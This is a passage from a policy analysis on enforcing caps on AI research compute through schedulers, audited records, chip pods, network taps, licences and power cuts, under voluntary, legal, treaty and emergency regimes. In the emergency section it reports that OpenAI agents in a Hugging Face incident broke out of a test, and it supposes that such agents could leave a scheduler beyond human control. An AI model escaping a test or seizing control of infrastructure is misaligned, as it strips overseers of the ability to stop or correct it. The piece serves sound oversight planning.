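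Enforcing the cap at the scheduler loses the least permitted work, followed by records and pods, and the other three points lose far more. Weaker demand narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If customers wanted only 34,000 chips, the number they had before the cap, they would lose 11.4 million GPU-hours under the meter instead of 26.9 million, and still none under the scheduler.

Disagreement about what counts as research affects the scheduler and the records equally. Anthropic said publicly in September that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen would count any work that helped capabilities at all. Suppose the invented company had 5,000 chips on safety research that also helped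 capabilities a little. It would be using 20% under a rule like Anthropic's and 25% under Dean and Larsen's, a difference almost as large as the audit error.

Hidden chips raise the true total under almost every method, because only a meter built into the chips would limit them. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would add 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks, equal to half the research allowance.

The order reverses if the company can label any research job as customer service and nobody can check. A scheduler quota then allows up to 33.6 million GPU-hours of research, five times the cap, and unaudited records are no better. The meter still limits the total to 6.72 million. Pods fall in between because they prevent the largest runs, whatever the company calls them. The choice of enforcement point therefore depends mostly on whether someone independent can check what the jobs are for.

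### A voluntary promise

A company that chooses to limit itself can start with a scheduler quota and published records, which cost little and let it keep its chips in use. Outsiders then need some reason to believe the figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic reported how it allocates compute and said it would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk-assessment teams.

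At the invented company, such evaluators should receive an automatic notice of every quota change, because a change lasting one day can release 1.92 million GPU-hours. They could also use a software monitor on the links between machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install in a couple of person-weeks.

This combination would not stop a company that had decided to cheat, and a company that sees its rivals pulling ahead may withdraw the promise. The combination's most lasting benefit may be the practice it gives companies. Dean and Larsen argue that lawmakers could write a workable rule more quickly if companies had already built and tested the records.

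### A domestic law with auditors

A law can give auditors the right to see the records and can penalise false ones, which makes it reasonable to keep the cap in the scheduler. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, already has much of what such a law would need, though it contains no compute cap. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill would have a federal agency license independent auditors and require frontier developers to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate as well as whether it followed them. The draft could not force a company to act on the auditor's advice, although a Trahan aide said the final bill would.

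If the auditors found a 6% error only after a year, the company could have done 52.6 million GPU-hours of undeclared research by then. That is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three quarters of the training compute at which California's law begins to apply. Reports every two weeks would limit how much could go undeclared, provided that someone checked them as they arrived.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of whom work on policy at the Institute for Progress, want any slowdown to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. That is a reason not to use a meter or a power cut for a routine domestic cap, since both would take most of the chips away from customers. The group is also not certain that slowing AI is worth the risk of bad regulation, and a cap that left customers alone would at least be easier to reverse.

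The regulator might also want to change the percentage. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust companies' compute allocations accordingly. To lower the cap from 20% to 10%, a scheduler's administrator changes one number and stops some jobs. With pods, technicians have to divide another 10,000 chips into about 139 groups, and reverse the work if the cap rises again. Lawmakers who expect frequent changes should therefore rely mainly on the scheduler and audits, and use pods for chips that will serve customers for a long time.

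Pods would make the auditor's work easier as well. Lucid Computing estimates that text averages about four bytes per token, so an auditor could compare the tokens in the company's log with the traffic through each pod's limiter. A pod that supposedly served customers all week but received almost no data was probably doing something else.

### An agreement between rival states

Governments that suspect each other can't rely on the company's administrators, or on an auditor one of the governments appoints. The worst case in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, is a government and all its companies cheating together. Cankaya expects that checking only the total compute used to train a model, or how compute is divided between training and inference, would not be enough.

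At the invented company, an audit error of 2.02 million GPU-hours amounts to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP every two weeks, nearly three times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for any single run. Even without any error, the 20,000 fast-linked chips could finish a run at that limit in 35 hours. A treaty with limits that low would have to put all 100,000 chips in pods, with exceptions only for runs that inspectors had approved. One pod of 72 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the limit, but the company could try to combine many pods, so the verifiers would also have to check what the pods were doing.

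Cankaya's design uses network taps to check individual jobs. For each record of traffic, the verifier receives only a hash, a short code that commits the company to the record without revealing it. The verifier later picks records at random, and the company enters the originals into a sealed environment in the same building. Other computers there rerun the work and report only whether it matches. The company's data never leaves the site, and neither side has to trust the other's chips.

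Random checks are powerful if the records are complete. In two weeks the company can perform 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ would be about 2.1% of its work. If the records cover equal amounts of computation and a false record always fails when rerun, the number of checks *n* needed for a 99% chance of finding one is given by

(1 − 0.021)ⁿ = 0.01

which gives about 220. Finding the violation is the easy part, because records can also fail through software errors or faulty chips. If one honest record in 10,000 failed, a million checks would produce 100 false alarms, and Cankaya notes that a verifier who treated each of them as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

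The best combination for this case is therefore a chip inventory, pods, network taps and guards, with electricity meters to check that the declared chips account for the power used. On-chip meters could be added later. Petrie's security blocks would go only into future chips, and Cankaya doubts that either side could prove that an advanced chip had no hidden functions.

Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally under 1%. Testing has barely begun. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first set-up of two servers with eight H100s each, which an independent team will attack without showing Lucid its plans. Testing on sixteen chips is a sensible start, but it can't establish whether the equipment would work across 1,389 pods.

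### An emergency within days

The 100,000 chips together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so in an emergency the government can use only controls that already exist. It could first order the company to set its research quota to zero while inspectors watch. Technicians could then unplug the fast links between racks, and the utility could cut power to machines the government no longer trusted the company to control.

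Dividing the network beforehand would make the power cut much less damaging. If the 20,000 fast-linked chips have their own electricity supply, the utility can switch off their 20 megawatts without affecting the 80 megawatts that serve customers. If research and customer jobs are mixed throughout the site, the company has to decide which jobs to stop when the utility cuts part of the power.

A cap on research may also be the wrong response. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident had broken out of a test. If agents like those were running among the customer jobs, the government would have to stop the customer jobs too, and it could not assume the scheduler was still under human control. The physical switches and cables would then be the most reliable option.

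The "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues is to refuse to renew usage licences, which would work only if the chips already required them. If the licences lasted a week and expired on different days, the chips could run for another half a week on average after renewals stopped. That would total 8.4 million GPU-hours, more than the research allowance for a fortnight. Daily licences would leave 1.2 million GPU-hours, still enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

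The government would also need legal authority. According to Transformer, the Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let it suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. MIRI's June report, *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development even if they wanted to. A regulator that wants to be able to cut power selectively should rehearse it, because the first attempt to cut 20 megawatts will probably reveal machines on the wrong circuit.

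### When two limits interfere

Combining limits can stop work that each would allow on its own. Suppose each chip has a licence for 100 hours and has used 70. The scheduler, which has plenty of research quota left, admits a 48-hour job on 20,000 chips. The licences run out after 30 hours. If the job saves its progress hourly, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 10,000 GPU-hours. Each hour spent waiting for new licences wastes another 20,000 GPU-hours.

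A licence that slows the chip on expiry, an option O'Gara and colleagues mention, can waste more. If the chips drop to an eighth of their speed, the remaining 18 hours of work would take 144. The scheduler still ends the job at its 48-hour limit. Between the slowdown and that limit, it deducts 360,000 GPU-hours from the researchers' allowance for work that would take 45,000 at full speed. The other 315,000 are almost 5% of their two-week allowance. To avoid this, the scheduler should check the chips' licences before admitting a job and renew any that would expire before it ends.

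Limits can also multiply. If a power shortage slows every chip to a fifth of its speed while the scheduler holds research to 20% of GPU-hours, research gets only 4% of the company's normal computing. The regulator should either decide beforehand whether the quota still applies during a shortage or define the quota in FLOP.

Two limits on the same link can conflict too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an alarm at two gigabytes per hour in addition to their limit of one megabyte per second. A pod that sent a steady 700 kilobytes per second, the peak they measured for image generation, would stay within the per-second limit but send 2.5 gigabytes in an hour and set off the alarm.

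Under a treaty, a power cut could look like cheating, because Cankaya's network taps send the verifier a continuous series of hashes and a gap suggests tampering. The taps therefore need their own power supply, and the operator should tell the verifier about a planned cut before it begins.
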